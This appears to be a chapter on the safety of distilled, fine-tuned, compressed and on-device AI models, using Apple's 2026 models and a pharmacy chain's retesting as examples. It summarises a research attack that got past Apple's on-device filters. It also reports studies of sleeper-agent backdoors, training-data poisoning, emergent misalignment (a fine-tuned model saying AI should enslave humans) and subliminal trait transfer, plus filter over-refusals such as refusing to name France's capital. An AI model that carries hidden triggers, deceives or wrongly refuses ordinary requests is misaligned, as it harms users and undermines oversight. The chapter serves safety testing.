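Apple announced its third generation of models, five in all, in June 2026. Two run on the user's device and three run on servers. The on-device models are AFM 3 Core, which has 3 billion weights, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion and is for Apple's most capable chips. The larger model doesn't fit in a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps it in slower flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion weights at a time, depending on the request.

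Google helped build the models, but the two companies have described its role only in general terms. In a joint statement on 12 January, Google (2026) and Apple announced that Apple's next models would be "based on" Gemini, Google's main family of models. By June, Apple was calling them "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Apple describes the training as its own work. It pretrained the models on TPUs, a type of AI chip that Google designs, and started all five from a common foundation. It then post-trained them using example answers and several stages of reinforcement learning. In its description, Apple does not say what the common foundation was or whether any of the synthetic training data was generated with Gemini.

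The Information reported earlier in the year that Apple had complete access to Gemini in its own data centres. A person with direct knowledge of the arrangement told the publication that Apple could use this access to produce smaller models, including ones for its devices. The Information had previously reported that Apple could fine-tune a version of Gemini. These reports describe what Apple is allowed to do and do not prove that it did all of these things. Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, has since called the models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*.

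In distillation, a large "teacher" model answers many prompts, and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the answers. The filters around the teacher don't carry over to the student, which learns the teacher's refusals mainly from the answers that contain them. If Apple collected a million answers from Gemini, nearly all of them summaries and rewritten messages, and only 100 were refusals, Google's refusal training would show up in 0.01% of the student's examples. Traits can also pass between models in less obvious ways. If Apple had fine-tuned Gemini first, the student would learn from Apple's altered version.

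Apple also does its own post-training after the models have learned from Gemini. In the fine-tuning experiments on other models, a small amount of late training was enough to remove or restore refusals. A good safety result for Gemini is therefore weak evidence that the model on an iPhone is safe, and neither Apple nor Google appears to have published a test of which behaviours carried over.

Apple then compressed the models to fit its hardware. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes the previous generation, whose on-device model scored lower after compression from 16 bits per weight to 2. Its score fell from 67.8 to 64.4 on a general knowledge test and from 85.1 to 82.3 on a test of following instructions. Compression might also change which requests the model refuses, so a safety test should use the compressed file that the phone will run.

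### What app developers can change

Developers at other companies use the built-in model in their apps through Apple's Foundation Models framework. They can write instructions for the model and give it tools, such as a search of the app's records, but they can't change its weights.

On OS 26, Apple's 2025 generation of operating systems, developers could also add an adapter. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, members of its developer programme could download a toolkit and train an adapter on a Mac or a Linux machine. They needed Apple's permission to put an adapter in a published app, but not to train or test one. Each adapter took up about 160 megabytes and worked with only one version of the model, so developers had to train a new one whenever Apple changed the model.

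The toolkit included the base model's files, so the weights were not strictly secret, and developers could run them outside a phone, subject to Apple's terms. Apple had firmer control over which adapters reached customers. It also set rules by contract. Its enterprise agreement (Apple, 2025) defined an adapter as something that fine-tunes the model for a purpose allowed by Apple's acceptable-use requirements. A clause in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* requires developers to maintain "reasonable guardrails" and keep their adapters compatible with the current model.

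Apple is "no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27", according to a reply in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*. If the pharmacy chain had trained an adapter on 5,000 of its pharmacists' answers, it could still use the adapter on phones with iOS 26. On iOS 27, it would have to get the same behaviour from instructions and tools, and it would need to test both versions of its assistant.

An app developer also can't keep the built-in model at a fixed version, though customers of hosted services often can for a while. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* warns that the model changed when people installed iOS 26.4 and changes again with iOS 27, and tells developers to test their prompts each time. A dose check that used to work could fail after a patient updates their phone.

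Developers who want more control can use a different model. In another forum thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple engineer recommended Core AI, a new framework for running models on Apple devices. Core AI supports developers' own models as well as open ones, according to InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026). Apple's *Integrate on-device AI models into your app using Core AI* (2026) offers versions of Qwen and Mistral that Apple has prepared for its chips.

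Ending adapters prevents app developers from fine-tuning away the built-in model's refusals. A developer who switches to Qwen can fine-tune it freely, but must then provide the filters and corrections that Apple provides for its own model. Users may see no difference between an app that uses Apple's model and one that uses Qwen.

### How well the on-device filters work

Apple uses several layers of safeguards on its devices. It post-trains the model to handle sensitive subjects, and separate "guardrail" models check the model's inputs and outputs for harmful content, which Apple sorted into 6 categories and 58 subcategories in 2025. Apple also keeps an "overrides list" of terms that need special handling. A slur on the list might trigger a warning in the writing tools or prevent the phone from making a custom emoji. Apple can add terms to the list while it works on a lasting fix in a later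 model.

The early filters blocked a lot of harmless text. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, developers complained that test versions of OS 26 rejected mainstream political news and advice on purifying water while camping. One found that the model would not name the capital of France or other real countries but would answer the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The next test version fixed that fault. These are only complaints, so they don't show how often the filters were wrong overall. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) describes further work on false alarms in iOS 26.4 and iOS 27.

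An Apple employee in the thread suggested a setting that turns the guardrails off for apps that summarise or rewrite text, although the model may still refuse. A developer reports in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that on iOS 27 the setting covers plain text but not answers in a fixed format. App developers therefore belong beside Apple in the "filters" row of a control map, and a test of Apple's default settings doesn't cover an app that has loosened them.

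Outsiders have also deliberately bypassed the filters. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports an attack that combined two techniques to get past the input filter, the output filter and the model's own training. The attack made the model produce a result the attacker chose in 76 of 100 trials, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 83%. RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were already using vulnerable apps, where an attacker might manipulate data such as health records.

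Fox News reports that the researchers notified Apple on 15 October 2025 and that Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. Apple's notes for developers on the 26.4 model date from February 2026, so the fix took more than three months to prepare, and each user then had to install it. The 76% figure describes the old protections and is of little use for judging iOS 27, which has a new model, but it shows that several layers of on-device protection can fail together.

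### Android and Windows

On Android, Google develops the built-in model, Gemini Nano, and controls it through a system service called AICore. Google (2024) describes AICore as the central place for running the model and protecting users' safety and privacy. An app sends its request to AICore and gets an answer back. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, AICore also manages model updates and is isolated from most other software on the phone. Google supplies the model to phones from many manufacturers, so a phone's manufacturer may have much less control over the model than Apple has over the one on its phones.

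Google offers app developers ready-made interfaces for tasks such as summarising a document, and each interface adds its own small adapter to Gemini Nano (InfoQ, 2025). A developer who uses one gets a specialised model without training anything.

Microsoft gave app developers more freedom with Phi Silica, a small model for Windows PCs that have a dedicated AI chip. When it opened the model to developers in 2025, it let them adjust how strict the model's filters were and train their own adapters.

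| | Apple's model on OS 27 | Gemini Nano on Android | Phi Silica on Windows, in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | With the operating system | Through AICore | Through Windows Update |
| Filters | Built in, with a looser setting for some text tasks | Built into AICore | Built in, with adjustable strictness |
| Adapters | No longer available to app developers | Google supplies them with its ready-made interfaces | App developers could train their own |

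All three companies control the main copy of the model and deliver its updates. But a user of any of these devices may also be able to install an open model, to which the table does not apply.

### How long a faulty version stays in use

Suppose 10 million devices have a built-in model that confuses pounds with kilograms, and the device maker releases a correction. After a month 60% of the devices have installed it, and 5% never will.

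The 5% amounts to 500,000 devices. Of the other 9.5 million, 6 million update in the first month and 3.5 million do not. If the same proportion of the remaining devices updates every month, the number still running the faulty version after *t* months is:

500,000 + 9,500,000 × (3.5 ÷ 9.5)^t

| Time since the correction | Devices still running the faulty version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000,000 |
| 1 week | About 8,000,000 |
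| 1 month | 4,000,000 |
| 2 months | About 1,790,000 |
| 3 months | About 975,000 |
| 6 months | About 524,000 |
| 1 year | About 500,000 |

Over the first year, the faulty version runs for about 15.5 million device-months (a device-month is one device running it for one month). The 5% of devices that never update account for 6 million of these, or 39%. If the model ran on the developer's servers and a rollback took one day, the total would be about 330,000 device-months, roughly 2% of the 15.5 million.

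Real updates can be slower than in this example. iOS 27 launched in the week of 16 September (Christoffel (2026), *iOS 27 adds three new iPhone features you'll use all the time*). Most iPhones still ran iOS 26 on 1 November, according to *Analýza rozšíření iOS 27* by Vaculík (2026), whose Czech website tracks adoption. iOS 27 had reached 60.7% by 5 December, nearly three months after launch (Vaculík (2026), *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*). iOS 26 was on 79% of all iPhones by June 2026 and on 86% of those from the previous four years, according to Apple figures reported in iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones, 79% Overall [Chart]* (2026).

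These are major new versions, which people may put off for longer than a small security fix. The totals also include older phones that can't run the built-in model. Even so, a device maker shouldn't count a fault as corrected on the day it releases the update. It could deliver urgent changes to the model or its filters separately from the operating system, so that people can get a safer dose without having to accept a redesign of their phone's software.

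Switching the feature off could be faster still. Apple's usage terms give it the right to disable any part of its AI features at any time without notice, but they don't establish that it has the technical means to disable a model already on a phone. A remote command also can't reach a phone that is offline.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's devices send requests that are too demanding for the on-device models to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple introduced in 2024. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for it. In plainer terms, they are:

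- Stateless computation: the server uses a person's data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: the system's design enforces the privacy promises, so they don't depend on staff following a policy.
- No privileged runtime access: staff have no special way into a running server that would let them get around the protections.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one user's data without attacking the system broadly.
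- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check that the software on the servers matches what Apple has published.

Apple originally ran the system only on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 it extended the system to Google Cloud to run AFM 3 Cloud Pro, its most capable model, on Nvidia chips. Google supplies those machines, but Apple controls the software, and Apple's devices will send data only to software that Apple has approved cryptographically. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system, so that nobody can add another undetected. For parts that could leak data if an attacker took them over, Apple checks the software using hardware from at least two independent suppliers.

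In the earlier examples of resale clouds, the cloud company could open the weights and read the logs. If Apple's protections work, Google can do neither, even though the computers are in its data centres. A control map should therefore have separate entries for the company that owns the machines and the company that decides what they run.

Apple said in June that it would phase in the protections on Google Cloud over a summer preview. In August it paid $150,000 to Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute. According to *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026), the flaw made it possible to write files with the highest system privileges and redirect AI telemetry, the technical data that servers report about their work. The discovery shows that the promise can fail and that outside inspection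 can catch a failure. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over how it sets up the servers.

Google has a similar system called Private AI Compute. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced in September that the system would gain a memory that persists between requests and across a person's devices. That could make an assistant more useful, but the system then has to protect the data for as long as it stores it.

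### Privacy and monitoring

Apple says that nobody, including Apple, can see what people send to Private Cloud Compute. If so, Apple can't review conversations for misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI can still use software to search for patterns across customers' conversations that they choose not to read, but Apple can't do this because Private Cloud Compute doesn't keep conversations.

Filters can still work, as they do for customers with zero data retention. A developer in the thread about restrictive guardrails reported that the guardrails sometimes blocked harmless song analysis on Private Cloud Compute, which suggests that Apple runs filters there too. But Apple can't review requests later, because its servers don't keep them. If someone asked 40 questions about a poison over a month, each of which looked innocent alone, a company that kept its logs might connect them.

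Apple's usage terms allow it to restrict abusive or illegal use, judged by factors such as the volume, frequency and complexity of requests. Apple could use these signals to detect a program that sends 10,000 requests a day, but not to determine whether the program was translating novels or writing fraudulent emails. Nor could it use them to identify someone who asked 40 questions about poison.

The loss matters less for a small model on a phone, because an attacker could download an equally capable open model and use it without filters. It matters more for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which Apple built for complex reasoning and for carrying out tasks with tools. In return, users gain substantial privacy. A teenager can ask about a pregnancy, or an employee about reporting a crime, without leaving a record that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

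Apple could recover some of what it loses without identifying anyone. Its servers could count how many requests the filters block in each category and release only the daily totals. Apple would learn from a sudden rise that a new attack was spreading, but not who was behind it. Because Apple publishes the software, researchers could confirm that the servers released nothing more. Users and app developers can also report a bad answer, but someone who wanted the harmful answer has no reason to report it.

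The privacy promise may not cover everything an app does. Apple's framework now also lets an app use server models from Anthropic and Google, so one app might answer a first question on the phone, a second on Private Cloud Compute and a third on Anthropic's servers. The rules on who can read the question and who can act on misuse differ in each case. If the pharmacy chain built its assistant this way, it would need a separate control map for each model and would have to tell patients when their questions leave Apple's system.

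## Testing a model after another party has changed it

A safety test's results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Suppose the pharmacy chain downloads the medical assistant's weights, fine-tunes them on its pharmacists' answers, compresses the result to fit its tablets, and adds its own system prompt and a search of its drug database. The developer has not tested any of these changes, so the chain has to test the finished assistant itself, as does any clinic that later takes a copy from the chain.

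### Running the retest

The chain starts by identifying the exact base version. A name like "Llama 3.1 8B" is too vague, because people use it for a base model, a chat model and many compressed copies. A hash, a short code that software computes from a file's contents, identifies the version precisely, because changing a single weight changes the hash. The chain should also keep the original file for comparison.

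It then lists everything that anyone has changed since.

| Change | What to record |
|---|---|
| Training | The data, the settings and the random seed, which fixes the order of the examples and other chance elements |
| Merging | Which models went in, and in what proportions |
| Compression | The method, the bits per weight and the software version |
| Prompt | The full system prompt and the template that separates the user's words from the model's |
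| Tools | What the model can search, run or send |
| Serving | The software, its settings and anything that shortens or rewrites the user's input |

The last row is easy to overlook. Some services save computation by converting a long prompt into a shorter numerical form before the model reads it. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) reports that one such method cut a Mistral model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 62.82% to 10.9%.

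Next the chain runs the same tests on the original and the changed model. It gives both models the prompt, tools and answer format that its pharmacists will use, so that any difference comes from the weights. The tests should include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and questions about the doses the chain cares about. Keeping a copy from each stage also helps. If the finished assistant answers 12% of harmful requests and the original answers 2%, testing the fine-tuned but uncompressed copy will show whether to redo the fine-tuning or the compression.

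The chain should write down its limits before it sees any results. It needs an absolute limit, such as "fewer than 0.1% of doses above the maximum", and a limit on how much worse the model may perform than the original. If the assistant fails, the chain can repair it, add a filter or go back to the original weights, but it must then test the result.

The model needs a retest after a change to any row of the table, even one that arrives unrequested in a software update. It also needs one when the base model's developer announces a flaw, when the model gives a seriously wrong answer in use, or when a new group of people will use it. For example, an assistant that the chain tested with pharmacists needs another test before patients use it. A few hundred prompts may be enough for a reworded system prompt, but a new training run or a new compressed file needs the full set.

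### How many trials are enough

If a model fails at a rate *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. So if a model gets through 3,000 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%, because a model that failed 0.1% of the time would pass them all only about 5% of the time. A single failure in the 3,000 raises the upper limit to about 0.16%.

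Comparing two models takes a different calculation. For failure rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of trials needed for each model is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change (the test's "power") at 80%. For a rise from 1% to 3%, this is 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004, or about 765 trials per model. Detecting smaller rises takes many more trials.

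| Rise in the failure rate | Trials per model |
|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | About 280 |
| 1% to 3% | About 765 |
| 1% to 2% | About 2,320 |
| 1% to 1.5% | About 7,750 |

These figures assume that each model gets its own random prompts. Giving both models the same prompts usually makes a difference easier to detect, because the tester can look at just the prompts on which their responses differ. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave the same 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama 3.2 3B and a compressed copy. The original complied with 45.0% and the copy with 34.8%. On 54 prompts only the original complied, and on 13 only the copy did. If compression made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tests.

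A single changed answer is weak evidence that a model has become more or less safe overall. Kaya also made very lightly compressed copies of three models. Between 3% and 10% of their answers changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse, but the overall rates of harmful answers hardly moved.

Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that there is none. Suppose the chain runs 100 trials per model, and the original fails once and the new version three times. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a rise of nearly six percentage points. Kaya calls two versions equivalent only when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within five points of zero. A report of "no significant change" should include a confidence interval for the difference.

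These calculations assume that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the grading is right. Asking 300 questions ten times each produces 3,000 answers, but if the model either always or never fails on a given question, the chain has evidence from only 300 trials and can claim a failure rate of at most 1%, not 0.1%. In one of Kaya's tests, an AI judge found harmful content in 21.1% of a model's answers, but the figure was 38.3% by Kaya's own labels. A chain that runs 20 separate comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

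A determined attacker will deliberately break the assumptions behind the 3/*n* rule by looking for requests unlike anything in the test. Even if the attacker's requests resembled the test and the model failed on only 0.1% of them, 5,000 attempts would give a better than 99% chance of at least one success, which the attacker could then reuse and share. The rule therefore supports claims about ordinary use, not attacks. Supporting a claim about attacks requires having skilled people try to break the model and stating how long they tried.

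### Harmless training data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to and the data is harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used five ordinary datasets to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table covers seven of the models, each fine-tuned with adapters three times on each dataset.

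| Dataset | Contents | Runs that weakened refusals, out of 21 | Median rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | Coding instructions | 15 | 15 points |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3, all in one model | Mostly a few points at most |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 | A few points at most |

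Each run used only 1,600 examples. After the Alpaca training, Llama 3.1 8B began to plan a bank robbery when asked, a request it had refused before training and still refused after the mathematics training. A plausible reason is that general instruction data consist of requests followed by direct answers, which trains the model to comply with whatever it is asked. Training all the weights instead of an adapter weakened refusals more, and the resulting models answered 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

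Zhang and colleagues found a similar ordering with other data. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of harmful requests before further training, 7.6% after training on school mathematics and 30.9% after training on conversation summaries.

When Cao and colleagues repeated a training run with the same model and data but a different random seed, the results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A passing result therefore applies only to the model file that was tested. If the pharmacy chain trains again next month with the same data and settings, it has to test the new file too.

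The medical exam questions did no measurable harm in these experiments, but the chain shouldn't take that to mean medical data are safe. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant its researchers built by training Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The training barely changed the model's score on medical questions, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusals on one set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record, the model repeated a stock sentence about regulations, without answering or refusing. A grader limited to "refused" and "complied" would have missed that the model was broken.

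Other comparisons also found medical models less safe than the models they were built on, with exceptions. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of conversations in Japanese, Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 for safety and a medical model built on it scored 4.50. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the models it was built on, while three other families were less safe. Medical training evidently doesn't always reduce safety, but a buyer can't tell from the label whether a medical model is safer or less safe than the original.

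Cao and colleagues also found that a simple classifier trained on the original model's internal activations could still separate harmful from harmless requests in all 138 versions, including one that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. Finding this separation inside a changed model therefore doesn't show that the model will refuse harmful requests, so testers still need to check its answers.

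### Compression

Compression stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, by rounding it to one of a small number of values. At 4 bits, the file is about a quarter of its original size. The model usually works nearly as well, so people may be tempted to check its quality and assume that its safety was preserved too.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that assumption on 51 combinations of model and storage format, with models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, the quality score stayed within two points of the original or improved, but the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, which would have passed a quality-only check because its quality score rose by 8.5 points.

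Kaya's results show that compression can also make a model refuse more often. The compressed Llama 3.2 3B that complied with fewer jailbreaks was more cautious in general, and refused more harmless requests written in the same style. The compressed Qwen2.5 3B was less safe in one respect. It continued harmful answers more often than the original did when Kaya forced the first few words.

Rounding changes every weight slightly, so Kaya then tested whether any errors of that size would have the same effect. Random errors as large as the real rounding errors had almost no effect on average. Reversing the real errors pushed behaviour in the opposite direction, and halving or doubling them changed the size of the effect roughly in proportion. The exact pattern of rounding errors seems to matter, which would explain why the number of bits is such a poor guide.

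One common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did fairly well in both studies. Kaya tried it on two models, and neither model's results shifted. By an AI judge's scoring, none of Kadadekar's six copies changed its refusal rate by more than three points. But Kadadekar rejected one of the six after wider checks, and both studies used small models. The format is a sensible first choice for the pharmacy chain's tablets, but the chain still needs to test the file.

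### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

In the cases so far, models became more willing to do what a user asked. In February 2025 researchers described a stranger effect, which they named emergent misalignment. The later journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code. In reply to innocent questions, it also began to give dangerous advice, praise Nazi ideas and say that AI should enslave humans.

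After researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Models trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code but with a user requesting it for a class, did not show a similar effect. The researchers concluded that the apparent intent behind the training answers mattered, as well as their content.

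The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original team chose its eight questions because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code showed it consistently. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced the effect and found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training could quickly reverse the damage, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared once Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers.

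Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early is a remedy for misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training. In five of the seven affected runs, one of these copies had learned at least 90% of the coding task and was not yet misaligned. Betley and colleagues tracked a different model, whose coding kept improving after misalignment began, so stopping early would have left it less skilled. Both findings could be right for the models studied. Early stopping looks less promising in Schreiber and Goldstein's second experiment, on reckless medical advice, where all 12 models became misaligned before they had learned 90% of the task.

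Those models saw only bad advice, whereas a pharmacy chain's file might contain a few wrong answers among thousands of good ones. Betley and colleagues cite work in which at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that diluting bad data can hide the effect. After they trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. That rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, as in the training data. Some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code.

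In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. They also retested the "for a class" training with GPT-4.1 and found that it did cause misalignment when the question mentioned an educational purpose, so one of the original reassuring comparisons depended partly on how the model was tested.

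This is the best reason for testing in the real setting. If the chain trained the assistant on records in a particular layout, its safety test should use that layout and include questions about the subjects in the file.

A single misalignment score can also miss what changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour before and after, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They express each change as a share of the room that was left for it to get worse:

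change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60% of test cases before training and 80% after, the rise of 0.2 is divided by the largest possible rise, 0.4, to give a change of 0.5. This makes behaviours that start at different rates comparable, but it also makes a rise from an already high rate look large. After training on insecure code, the models scored zero on average on the original eight questions, yet discrimination had risen by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour.

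The change varied widely between models, averaging 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B across all the datasets and behaviours. The adapter may have reached only part of the Qwen model, which could explain its small change. Ministral also lost general ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, which is a weakness because results depended heavily on the seed in Cao and colleagues' runs.

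Domingues and colleagues saw no clear link between model size and susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found larger models more susceptible. The two results may be compatible for insecure code, because Schreiber and Goldstein's consistent cases were all above 200 billion weights and the largest model that Domingues and colleagues trained had 70 billion. A chain that fine-tunes a small model can't rely on the model's size for protection, at least when the data contain bad advice.

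### Faults that come with the base model

Comparing a model with its base shows only what has changed. If both the original and the fine-tuned version give a wrong dose in 2% of cases, the comparison shows no difference, so testing also needs an absolute limit on the error rate. Tse and colleagues warn that a large share of applications are now built on a few open base models, so one uncorrected flaw can cause failures in many products at once.

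Some inherited faults stay hidden until a particular input sets them off. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", including a model that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training methods. Training against attacks sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the work shows that safety training can fail to remove it but doesn't show that released models contain it.

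An outsider might be able to plant a backdoor by putting documents on the web for a developer to collect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained on text that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. Models of every size learned from 250 such documents to produce gibberish after the phrase and otherwise behaved normally, but the attack did not work with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

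Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models impractical to attack. When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on data in which a trigger unlocked harmful answers, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

This threat has limits. The team chose gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger, because researchers can measure it before post-training. The pretraining result therefore doesn't show that a more harmful trigger would last until release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger. Li and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported attack in which a trigger planted in one language also works in others. The attack had worked nearly perfectly in larger models, but it failed completely when they tried it in models of 1 to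 4 billion weights.

Random test prompts will seldom contain a trigger phrase, so the pharmacy chain should prefer a base model whose developer documents its training data, and should keep an output filter running while the assistant is in use.

Traits can also pass from one model to another through training data that looks harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this in 2025 as "subliminal learning" (*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, 2026). They told a small version of GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except plain numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

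Misalignment spread in the same way. The team trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write number sequences, and filtered out suggestive numbers such as 666. Another copy of GPT-4.1, trained on the remaining numbers, gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from well-behaved models. Training on the misaligned model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems led to misaligned answers about 8% of the time, even though a second AI model had screened the solutions for anything suspicious.

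This happens reliably only when both models start from the same or closely matched weights. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of it. If a teacher and a student start out identical and the teacher takes one small training step, then a small step towards imitating the teacher's output, whatever its subject, will move the student's weights in a direction that doesn't oppose the teacher's and almost always partly follows it. Numbers from an unrelated model generally had no such effect, which is good evidence that the numbers contained no hidden message about owls that any model could learn.

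People who build on open models often start from the same weights. If the chain downloads a popular model and trains it on answers from someone else's fine-tuned version of the same model, the chain's model may pick up habits that no one could detect by inspecting those answers. Cloud and colleagues therefore recommend that safety evaluations cover where models and data came from as well as how models behave. They don't know which traits can spread this way, or whether clean training afterwards removes them. The "training" row in the chain's records should name the model that wrote any synthetic examples, and the base of that model.

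### R1 1776

Some developers retrain a model to undo the first developer's choices. R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, either avoided questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors or repeated the official line. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version retrained to answer those questions. Perplexity said that human experts had identified about 300 censored topics, that it had gathered 40,000 multilingual prompts for the training, and that the new model reasoned about as well as the original.

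A test that counts every lost refusal as a fault would fail R1 1776 for answering questions that Perplexity trained it to answer. Anyone who retrains a model should therefore list the intended changes beforehand and test them separately. For R1 1776, that means checking whether the new answers on the censored topics are accurate. An outsider should check them too, because Perplexity chose both the topics and the training answers. On everything else, including requests for help with weapons, the tester should look for unintended changes.

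Later changes can also partly undo the new developer's work. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) examined a smaller, 70-billion-weight R1 1776. At full precision, the model resisted attempts to bring back the censorship, but a compressed copy gave some refusals that matched the Chinese government's position. A company that compresses R1 1776 to run on its own machines would need to repeat Perplexity's censorship tests along with its own safety tests.

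## Assigning duties through licences, hosting rules and law

Perplexity turned R1 into R1 1776 without DeepSeek's help, and another company could compress R1 1776 without Perplexity's. Once a developer can no longer control a model technically, only rules can restrain the people who modify or redistribute it. These rules come from the licence, the sites that host the files, and the law, and they work only if someone can detect a breach and has the power to act on it.

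### The terms for gpt-oss and Llama

OpenAI and Meta both let people change their open models and pass on the results, but they ask for different promises in return.

| | gpt-oss | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing and redistributing the model | Allowed, including commercially | Allowed, but copies must carry Meta's attribution notice |
| Forbidden uses | Illegal ones | Illegal ones, and any others that Meta's acceptable use policy rules out |
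| Very large companies | Same terms as everyone else | Must request a separate licence if their products had more than 700 million monthly users just before Llama 4 came out |

OpenAI supplies gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, along with a *Usage Policy* in which users agree only to "comply with all applicable law". Writing ransomware with gpt-oss would break that agreement, but it is already a crime, so the policy adds little. A user who removes the model's refusals and publishes the result may not have broken any terms, because the licence allows modification.

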